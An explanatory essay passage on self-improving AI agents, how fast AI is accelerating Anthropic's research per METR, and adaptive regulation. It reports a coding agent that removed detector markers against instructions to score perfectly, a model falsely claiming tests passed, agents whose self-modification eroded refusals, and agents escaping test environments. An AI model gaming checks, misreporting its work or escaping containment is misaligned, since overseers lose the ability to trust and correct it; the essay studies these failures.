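1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
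2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its test tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to Python software, up from 20%. A separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from mundane changes, such as giving itself a tool to replace a few words in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

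The archive mattered because two of the versions that led to the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Zhang and colleagues class SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent that Robeyns and colleagues developed at about the same time, as a hill-climber, meaning it looks for immediate gains and so may get stuck. But an archive also keeps flawed agents available as parents, and their descendants can inherit the flaws. OpenAI could remove the flattering GPT-4o by restoring one earlier version, whereas removing a bad change from a family of agents requires finding every descendant that carries it.

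Other designs leave even less time for inspection. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools in the middle of a task.

### A perfect score

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes falsely reported using its tools. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues tasked the Darwin Gödel Machine with eliminating this behavior, using a score from 0 to 2.

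To detect fake tool calls, researchers had the agent's code write special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers later appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 through legitimate changes, such as deleting invented tool results from its output. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing even though the model could still imitate tool calls.

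The researchers had hidden the detector from the agents, and they report that cheating was more common when it was not hidden. But hiding it was not enough, because the detector relied on markers written by code the agent could edit. Anyone who chose agents by score alone would have chosen this one. The system keeps a record of every agent's code changes, which shows exactly what this agent did.

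### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure, which its designers had written for coding, to turn its test logs into a proposal for changing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved that procedure into the code the agent may edit. They tested the new system on two tasks outside ordinary coding, running each method five times. The table gives median scores on unseen tasks.

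| Task | Starting agent | Original Darwin Gödel Machine | The same, adapted by hand | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which papers a conference accepted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The starting agent scored zero on the first task because it answered in the wrong format, which makes the gains look larger than they are. Hyperagents worked without the engineers' adaptation, but their results were not statistically significantly different from the hand-adapted system's.

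A further experiment tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents. The researchers moved them to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, and froze the improvement procedure. After 50 rounds, the procedures from earlier runs had produced graders that scored 0.63, while the original procedure had produced none that scored above 0. Transferring only the improvement procedure gave almost the whole benefit (0.62), while transferring only the task-solving part gave little (0.10). The agents had built tools to track scores and store lessons. In one entry, an agent noted that its latest paper reviewer accepted 94% of papers and attributed this to an earlier over-correction.

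This is evidence that a system can improve its own method of improvement, but it does not show self-accelerating improvement, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. When they let the procedure keep changing for 200 rounds, agents with the head start reached 0.64 and agents without it reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Four routes to worse behaviour

None of these scores measures whether an agent stays safe as it changes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this by examining changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it performs its steps). They coined the word "misevolution" for self-modification that leads to unintended harm.

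Researchers tested AI systems that retrain their own models on problems the systems set themselves. Every model trained this way became less safe on the standard tests, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In two models tracked over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-training. An agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

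One coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and saved the strategies that worked to its memory. An automatic method spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps in another agent's workflow to raise its coding score. The researchers then gave both agents harmful coding requests.

| Result on harmful requests | Before | After | After, with a warning in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
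| Memory: agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: agent refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow produced three answers independently and combined them. Although this looked harmless, the combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request might also be the most dangerous. The warnings helped in both cases but did not restore the original behaviour.

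Memory can also fail suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily until about round 60, then began to act against the company's interests. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This is the same problem GPT-4o had with thumbs-up ratings, except that here nobody at a company had chosen the reward.

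In the tool experiments, agents received 25 pairs of tasks. They could build a tool in the first task of each pair and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. Across eight models, agents built or used tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In a separate test, the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. When instructed to check for danger first, it refused 69% of the time.

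The hidden code was an attack, so the last result shows gullibility rather than drift. No attacker shaped the changes in the other experiments, though the refusal tests still needed someone to make a harmful request. These experiments show that ordinary self-improvement can erode safety, but most of the percentages come from one or a few systems per route, so they are a poor guide to how much safety another agent would lose.

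### How often does it happen?

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested self-modifying assistants without an attacker. The researchers invented a person with 89 files, including emails, calendars and bank records, and gave that person an AI assistant. The assistant first did ordinary tasks in which feedback encouraged a lasting change to its instructions, memory or skills. The researchers switched off self-modification and gave it later tasks where the changed behaviour might be inappropriate. A copy that never changed did the same tasks for comparison. In one example, the changed assistant shared access details that the recipient did not need, while the unchanged copy withheld them.

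With all three underlying models, the changed assistants failed safety tests that their unchanged copies passed. They also completed more tasks in all but one comparison, so an owner who looked only at completed work would have seen an improvement in most cases. The benchmark does not measure how often changed assistants fail, because it starts with safety tests that the unchanged assistant passes, then revises the tasks up to five times in search of a failure. One of the three models, Kimi K2.5, also served as the judge.

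The wider literature has the same gap. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found no study that establishes how often agents drift when nobody is attacking them. In one experiment it cites, attackers supplied a tenth of the evidence from which agents learned, and got their material into 546 of 600 new skills in one system and 369 of 600 in another. Those figures depend on the strength of the attack, so they cannot be used to estimate how often agents drift without one.

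The survey's closest example to ordinary use is a benchmark that lets agents decide what to remember from a conversation. Agents later failed in 71.9% of cases where they had stored something and 45.0% of cases where they had not. Memory may not explain the difference, because the conversations that led agents to store a claim may have been more misleading to begin with.

Chen and colleagues propose separate tests with and without an attacker. In the test without one, researchers would put the same safety questions to an agent before and after many ordinary updates and measure how far its answers had moved. They would also count what the survey calls promotions, in which a lesson from one task becomes a general rule:

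safe promotion rate = promotions that pass a safety check ÷ all promotions.

If an agent turned 40 lessons into rules and 36 passed, its pass rate would be 90%. An agent that turned no lessons into rules would have no pass rate, rather than a perfect one. The test might show that no drift happens.

### Change, isolation and constant safety

Some researchers think drift is unavoidable under certain conditions. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), which the survey cites, argues that a system cannot keep changing, stay isolated and remain constantly safe all at once. "Isolated" here means that each version learns only from data that the previous version produced, and that no outside signal about safety enters after the start.

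If each version depends only on the one before, later versions cannot recover knowledge of the safety standard that an earlier one has lost. Such losses can easily happen by chance. Suppose the right response to some rare danger makes up one in 1,000 of a model's outputs, and the next version trains on 1,000 of them. The chance that the sample contains no example of that response is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, in which case the next version has nothing to learn it from.

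Chen and colleagues treat the trilemma as a design constraint that forces designers to give up one of the three, not as a law that makes every self-modifying system unsafe. This reading is better because the argument shows that a system cannot recover lost information by itself, but not that it must lose information. The program that prints a new number each night, for example, keeps changing without any outside signal and stays safe. Designers can also end the isolation by adding fresh examples, fixed safety tests or human review.

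The Darwin Gödel Machine shows why the narrow definition matters. People wrote its coding tasks, so it gets outside information in every round, but those tasks don't test for safety. The loop is therefore isolated with respect to safety unless someone reads the code changes.

### What screening costs

An outside check helps only if it can tell good updates from bad ones. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with agents that learn to trade in simulated markets based on real price data. The model stays fixed while the agent rewrites a document of skills. At each update, the agent proposes candidate revisions, and a rule decides whether to save one. The researchers compared an open rule with a safeguarded one that checks for improvement and for lost abilities, then tested every candidate on market episodes that neither rule had used.

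| | Open rule | Safeguarded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Share of accepted updates that helped on unseen episodes | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Agreement between the agent's own tests and unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |

An update counts as "harmful" if the agent traded worse afterwards. The last row explains the other results. The safeguards cut the harm mainly by accepting far fewer updates, and they did not make the agent's tests any better at predicting which updates would help.

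According to the first two rows, the safeguards avoided 6.2 harmful updates per 100 decisions and gave up 16.5 improvements, or about 2.7 improvements for each harmful update. Strict screening is therefore worthwhile if a harmful update does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a missed improvement would have done good. That is likely for an agent that could delete a hospital's records, but less likely for one that sorts holiday photos. An agent can also propose a missed improvement again, whereas some harms are permanent. In this experiment, the safeguarded agents also had better trading results, on average, on all the unseen tests.

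Even with screening, the risk of accepting a harmful update builds up. If each decision independently has a 6.2% chance of letting one in, the chance of at least one passes 50% at the eleventh decision, compared with the sixth under the open rule. An agent that updates itself every hour would reach its eleventh decision before the end of its second working day. An approver therefore needs a way to find and undo bad updates after approval, as well as a strict test beforehand.

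Generating more candidates also does not help if the test used to choose among them is weak. When the researchers let agents propose four candidates instead of one, the best candidate improved, but the agents did worse in unfamiliar markets. Having more candidates makes it more likely that one looks good by luck. As models improve, proposals become easier to produce, so whether self-modification helps will increasingly depend on the quality of the tests.

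Averages can mislead an approver as well. One method, SkillOpt, lost earlier abilities slightly less often than an agent that never changed (20.8% of cases against 23.6%), but in its worst tenth of cases it lost about 70% more. No method reliably dropped an old rule after a market change made it wrong.

Zhou and colleagues point out that timing involves a similar choice, since adopting a change early uses fresh feedback, while waiting allows broader tests. One compromise is to approve a change only for the kind of task on which it helped. Chen and colleagues argue for this separation because success on one task does not justify applying the lesson everywhere. The SEABench assistants made the mistake of applying lessons too broadly.

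### A fixed model underneath

Most of these systems leave the underlying model unchanged, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation of their own system. They imagine agents that rewrite their training code to produce new models, but they did not try this because of the computation it would take.

The limit on what an agent can do changes whenever someone installs a better model. The researchers took the best SWE-bench agent, which had evolved using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and replaced that model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent then solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the starting scaffold with the same new model solved 19.0%. A scaffold that an inspector approved with one model may therefore be able to do much more with the next, so the approval should lapse when the model changes.

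Small experiments are good at showing that a failure is possible. An agent built on a 2024 model needed two modifications to defeat a detector it could not see, and it would be rash to assume that stronger agents cannot do the same. The experiments are much worse at predicting how often failures will happen, because a stronger model may be better both at recognising danger and at finding shortcuts. In the memory tests by Shao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most easily misled of seven leading models and GPT-5 the least, so general ability alone did not determine how easily a model was misled.

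They also provide little evidence about systems whose weights change in every round. Zhou and colleagues note that the deeper a change goes, the more decisions it can affect and the harder it becomes to trace. The self-training evidence comes from models with 7 to 70 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones. When a company's AI helps to train its successor, the model itself changes, and no experiment described here tests that at anything close to full scale.

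## How much of AI research does AI now do, and can outsiders tell?

Evidence on how much AI helps train its successors has to come from inside the few companies that build the largest models. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published its findings from eleven weeks at Anthropic. It judged that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the evidence METR found most informative.

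### The loop and its brakes

An AI researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, runs the code on many chips, reads the results and decides what to try next. AI now helps with much of this. If that help produces a better model sooner, that model can help more with building the next one.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose one round of improvement takes 12 months, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each round needs 1.2 times as much work as the last, the second round takes 12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 9.6 months and the third 7.7. If each round needs 1.8 times as much work, the second takes 14.4 months and the third 17.3, even though the AI helps just as much.

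Experiments also take computing power and time, however fast the researchers are. If a ten-day project consists of five days of coding and five days of waiting for results, an AI that makes coding 12 times faster shortens the project to 5.4 days, making it only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. The need for judgement also limits progress, because somebody has to choose which experiments to run on the available chips.

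### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the figures.

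The main one comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only errors in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

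Based on everything they had seen, most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast" for well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain. If that guess is right and the rate has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

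None of this means that Claude is improving itself unattended. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

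In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how the figure could be compatible with the company progressing only twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment and wrote in a personal capacity.

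A model's capability depends on how much computation goes into training it and how efficiently the training methods use that computation. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double that total without faster growth in computation, methods must contribute three units, so they have to improve three times as fast. If methods used to contribute two units out of three, doubling the total would require five units from them, or 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

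Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, using a standard economic formula in which progress grows with the square root of labour. Under that assumption, making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about 10 times.

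That is close to the 12 in the polls, but the match only weakly supports either number, because Cotra's answer depends heavily on the assumption about labour. If labour counted for a third instead of a half, researchers would need to do 8 to 27 times as much work, even before allowing for the loss of easy ideas. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In April, after Anthropic had described a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted such a claim strictly, as meaning that the company would be just as happy to give up AI if its staff could do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. The author thought a gain of that size very unlikely.

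### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic has published several measures of its own. Tom's Hardware reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and tools. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes a later figure from the company's securities filing. In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work.

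| Measure | Change | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September | Who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do |
| Code per engineer | 8 times an earlier level in spring 2026, over 45 times the 2024 level in summer | Quantity, not value |
| Success on the hardest, least specified coding tasks | Up 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026 | Whether the code met the goal |
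| Speeding up a piece of training code | About 3 times in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 | One task that a clock can score |
| Research work led by Claude | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic's models' ratings of who led, with people supervising |

The code counts are the weakest evidence of faster research. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The figure rose from eightfold to 45-fold between spring and summer, though the baselines may differ, since Tom's Hardware quotes the first as a comparison with 2021–2025. Nobody suggests that research sped up fivefold in that time. Engineers are producing more code because it now takes less effort to produce.

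The share of research that Claude leads is closer to what a regulator would want to know. But the ratings come from models made by the company whose progress is being measured, and "led" can cover anything from choosing the question to carrying out a detailed plan. An outside body could ask people to rate a random sample of the same projects without seeing the models' answers. A large disagreement would show that the 26% figure depends heavily on the rater.

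### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company had the right to remove anything not already public. METR could tell readers that evidence was missing and whether a conclusion depended on it, but not what the evidence showed.

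| Evidence | METR | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trend, including unreleased models | Saw it | Can read METR's analysis |
| Estimates of progress in algorithms | Saw them | Cannot see them |
| Details of bottlenecks, and company forecasts | Saw them | Cannot see them |
| Direct use of unreleased models | Did not request it | Has none |
| Division of computing power between capabilities and safety | Lost the planned check when Anthropic dropped it midway | Cannot see it |

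According to METR, Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The redactions have a serious justification, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the whole industry harder to govern. They also suit a company that wants to stay ahead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. A public regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality could read the evidence without passing it to rivals, much as bank examiners read loan files.

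METR depends on goodwill, whereas such a regulator would not. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most information about the technology and its risks has come from the companies themselves.

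### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarised the public version as saying that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

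The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy, as revised in July, refers to it. According to Cotra, the policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, when automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thinks it already has.

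METR's figure doesn't settle whether Cotra is right, because it compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic. Doubling that period's rate may not amount to doubling the fastest sustained rate. A threshold of two is also hard to apply when reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The company decides doubtful cases unless a policy specifies who should.

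The public learned of METR's doubts on 5 November, about twelve weeks after the August report. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, in those twelve weeks it made progress that would previously have taken almost six months.

METR (2026) had also criticised the previous report, the February edition. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion on later tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in a key field. The conclusion was probably correct, but a reader with only Anthropic's report would have had much less reason to accept it.

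### Why measurement is getting harder

The full title of METR's next publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that once models solve nearly every problem in a benchmark, a better model cannot score much higher. METR reported that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly close to this point. Testers need longer and harder tasks, and then have to pay skilled people to attempt them for comparison.

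Even the established measures need careful reading. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Fithian found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. While the EU wrote its AI Act, the time horizon rose an estimated fiftyfold, from one minute to 50, and much of that rise falls in this easier range.

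The trend seems more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Controlled experiments have also become difficult to run. METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 20% in early 2025, and it began a larger study that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new data were unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who expect the most help are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the study underestimate the benefit.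 METR also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

### What a regulator with less access could know

A regulator that sees only released models sees progress late and with gaps. Suppose a company's score normally rises by 10 points a year, then rises by 20. This could be a single jump, after which progress returns to 10 points a year, or a lasting doubling of the rate. The two look the same after one year, and the regulator needs later models to tell them apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump with Mythos Preview in spring 2026, but that the unreleased models METR included make a lasting change more likely.

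This regulator also could not tell what had caused the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may simply be a larger model trained with more computation, in which case progress could soon slow again. There was no reliable public estimate of that computation, but METR could reject faster growth in computation as the explanation because it had seen Anthropic's figures.

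Companies could easily report some of the missing facts, such as when most of their staff began using a new model, how it scored on fixed tests and how much computation its training took. These facts don't reveal training methods, but rivals might still learn something from them, so companies could give them to a regulator in confidence. They would not show how much of the acceleration AI caused, which Anthropic's own staff disagreed about even with full access.

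Outsiders also learn about incidents late and only in part. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. OpenAI's agents escaped in July, and by mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

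### Do the gains extend to judgement?

The best evidence for acceleration comes from tasks with answers that a program can check. Salvaggio explains that models improve fastest on these tasks because they can be trained with a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem, a program marks the answer right or wrong, and training strengthens whatever produced the right answers. This works well for code and mathematics, but Salvaggio argues that progress there doesn't show that models are gaining the other abilities that research needs.

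His question about the "self" in self-improvement is partly about the source of the signal that replaces a person's judgement in every automated loop. A loop that uses only its own output may converge on the same few ideas. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on the research questions from unpublished papers by human scientists, who then graded the agents' work. The agents handled the engineering but failed at the research, and they kept pursuing approaches that plainly hadn't worked.

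Models also showed weak judgement in METR's November tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when staff graded its work by hand, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be cautious when a company lets its models rate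 their own contributions.

These results count against the idea that AI can do research in a closed loop without people. They do not refute METR's estimate, because at Anthropic people still supply much of the judgement while AI does more of everything else. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas. Trying more ideas can speed up research even if AI gets no better at choosing between them, until the people who do the choosing become the bottleneck.

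### When might AI do all of it?

Forecasts of full automation differ by more than a decade. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who projected from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra calls superintelligence within a year the "naive extrapolation" if acceleration compounds. Salvaggio quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

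These forecasts rest on short data series. A share that rose from under 1% to 26% in six months may keep rising as fast, or it may slow sharply once only tasks that need judgement are left. But recent cautious forecasts have not done well. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

The researcher Ege Erdil is among those who expect a longer wait. In a debate Patel published in November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert. A law proposed in December 2026 would enter into force in about March 2030 if it took as long as the EU's AI Act.

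## Can rules change as fast as what they regulate?

A law that takes more than three years to pass can still keep up with AI if it includes a procedure for officials to revise it as evidence comes in. This approach is called adaptive regulation, and some versions have worked for decades in other industries. Those versions rely on mistakes that people can notice, survive and trace to a cause, and not all AI mistakes meet those conditions.

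### Small steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known defence of gradual policy in *The science of "muddling" through* (1959), which describes an official deciding how to respond to inflation. In theory, the official should rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings. The official should then list every possible policy, including abolishing markets, and work out which one achieves the most. Nobody has the time or knowledge to do that. Lindblom thought officials do better to pick a simple goal, such as stable prices, compare a few policies close to the current one, and adjust the policy when the results disappoint.

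*Muddling Through*, a teaching summary from the University of Utah, points out that people can agree on a small step without agreeing on its purpose. For example, an AI company and its critics might both accept a duty to report incidents, the company to avoid stricter rules and the critics to gather evidence for them. But making policy in small steps ignores important outcomes and alternatives, so the summary recommends keeping future options open and setting points for review.

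In a 1979 sequel, Lindblom argued that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than a rare big reform. But the policy scholar Yehezkel Dror had objected in 1964 that small steps work only when existing policy is broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the remedies change slowly. Those conditions fit road maintenance better than AI. When a new model can do something no earlier model could, existing rules may be a poor place to start.

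### Rules with a review date

Muddling through also depends on officials returning to old rules, which they seldom do. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told US agencies to review their existing rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, found that only Bush's 90-day review left a public account of its results, and a senior Republican adviser later struggled to name specific changes it had produced.

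McCray and colleagues looked for a more demanding practice, which they call planned adaptation. A programme qualifies if it commits in advance to re-examining a rule and gathers new evidence to do so. They screened 32 US initiatives and dropped more than half because they could not confirm that these steps had happened or had changed anything of substance. Some of the rest changed rules without gathering evidence, while others gathered evidence but left their rules as they were. The highway safety agency, for instance, studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result. Only five programmes qualified, covering air pollution, air transport, medicines, and human and animal nutrition.

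The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the latest research, outside experts check the summary, and other officials then decide whether to change the limit. The EPA first aimed its limit on airborne particles at visible smoke. As studies linked smaller particles more closely to illness, it turned to particles under 10 micrometres across and later to those under 2.5. Congress also paid for ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues cite two estimates that together imply that controlling particles provides about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all US regulation. Even so, the EPA has missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after courts ordered it to.

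Setting a date to review a rule creates demand for evidence about it. If everyone regards the rule as permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for research that might show it is wrong.

McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons why such programmes are rare. Agencies find it harder to enforce a rule that may soon change, and they have little money for revisiting old ones. Companies may prefer a bad rule they can plan around to a better one that keeps changing. The push for existing programmes usually came from outside the agency. The survey is good evidence that planned adaptation is feasible, but it did not compare the results with those of fixed rules.

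Five years between reviews is far too long for AI. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double 15 times in that period, a more than 30,000-fold increase. A regulator could instead hold a review whenever a measured ability has doubled, or after a set number of updates.

Drug regulators can act before the evidence is complete. Under adaptive licensing, they approve a drug earlier, but only for patients whose likely benefits justify the risk. They then follow those patients through registries and health records and adjust the licence. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) presents this as a form of planned adaptation. The equivalent for an AI model is a staged release, in which each wider group of users gets the model only after good results from the previous group. But the small group that tried the GPT-4o update liked it, so staging helps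 only if someone measures the right thing.

### Getting companies to cooperate

Reviews need information from companies, which have reasons to withhold it. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a ladder of sanctions. The regulator starts with persuasion and, if a company does not respond, moves up to a warning, a fine, prosecution, and finally the suspension or loss of its licence. If the company begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. The threat of losing its licence gives a company a reason to respond to persuasion, so the regulator seldom has to carry out that threat.

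Italy's data protection authority started near the top of the ladder with ChatGPT, imposing a temporary ban in spring 2023 over privacy concerns, as Currie and colleagues describe. It lifted the ban about a month later, after OpenAI made changes. The threat of a ban becomes less credible as more people depend on a product, which weakens every lower rung. The ladder also assumes that everyone can tolerate a company's first offence. Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker tested the theory on large Australian companies in 2009 and found mixed support.

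Experimentalist governance relies on comparison more than on threats. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin described it in *Learning from Difference* (2008), using examples from the EU. Central and local bodies agree on a broad goal, such as clean rivers. The local bodies choose their own methods, report their results and explain them to their peers, and everyone then revises the goals and methods in light of what worked. The EU's water law of 2000 follows this pattern and aimed for good conditions in nearly all waters by 2015, but the European Environment Agency reported in 2024 that only 37% of surface waters had reached good ecological status. Comparing results therefore doesn't guarantee success, but the share might have been even lower without the law, so the figure doesn't settle whether the method works.

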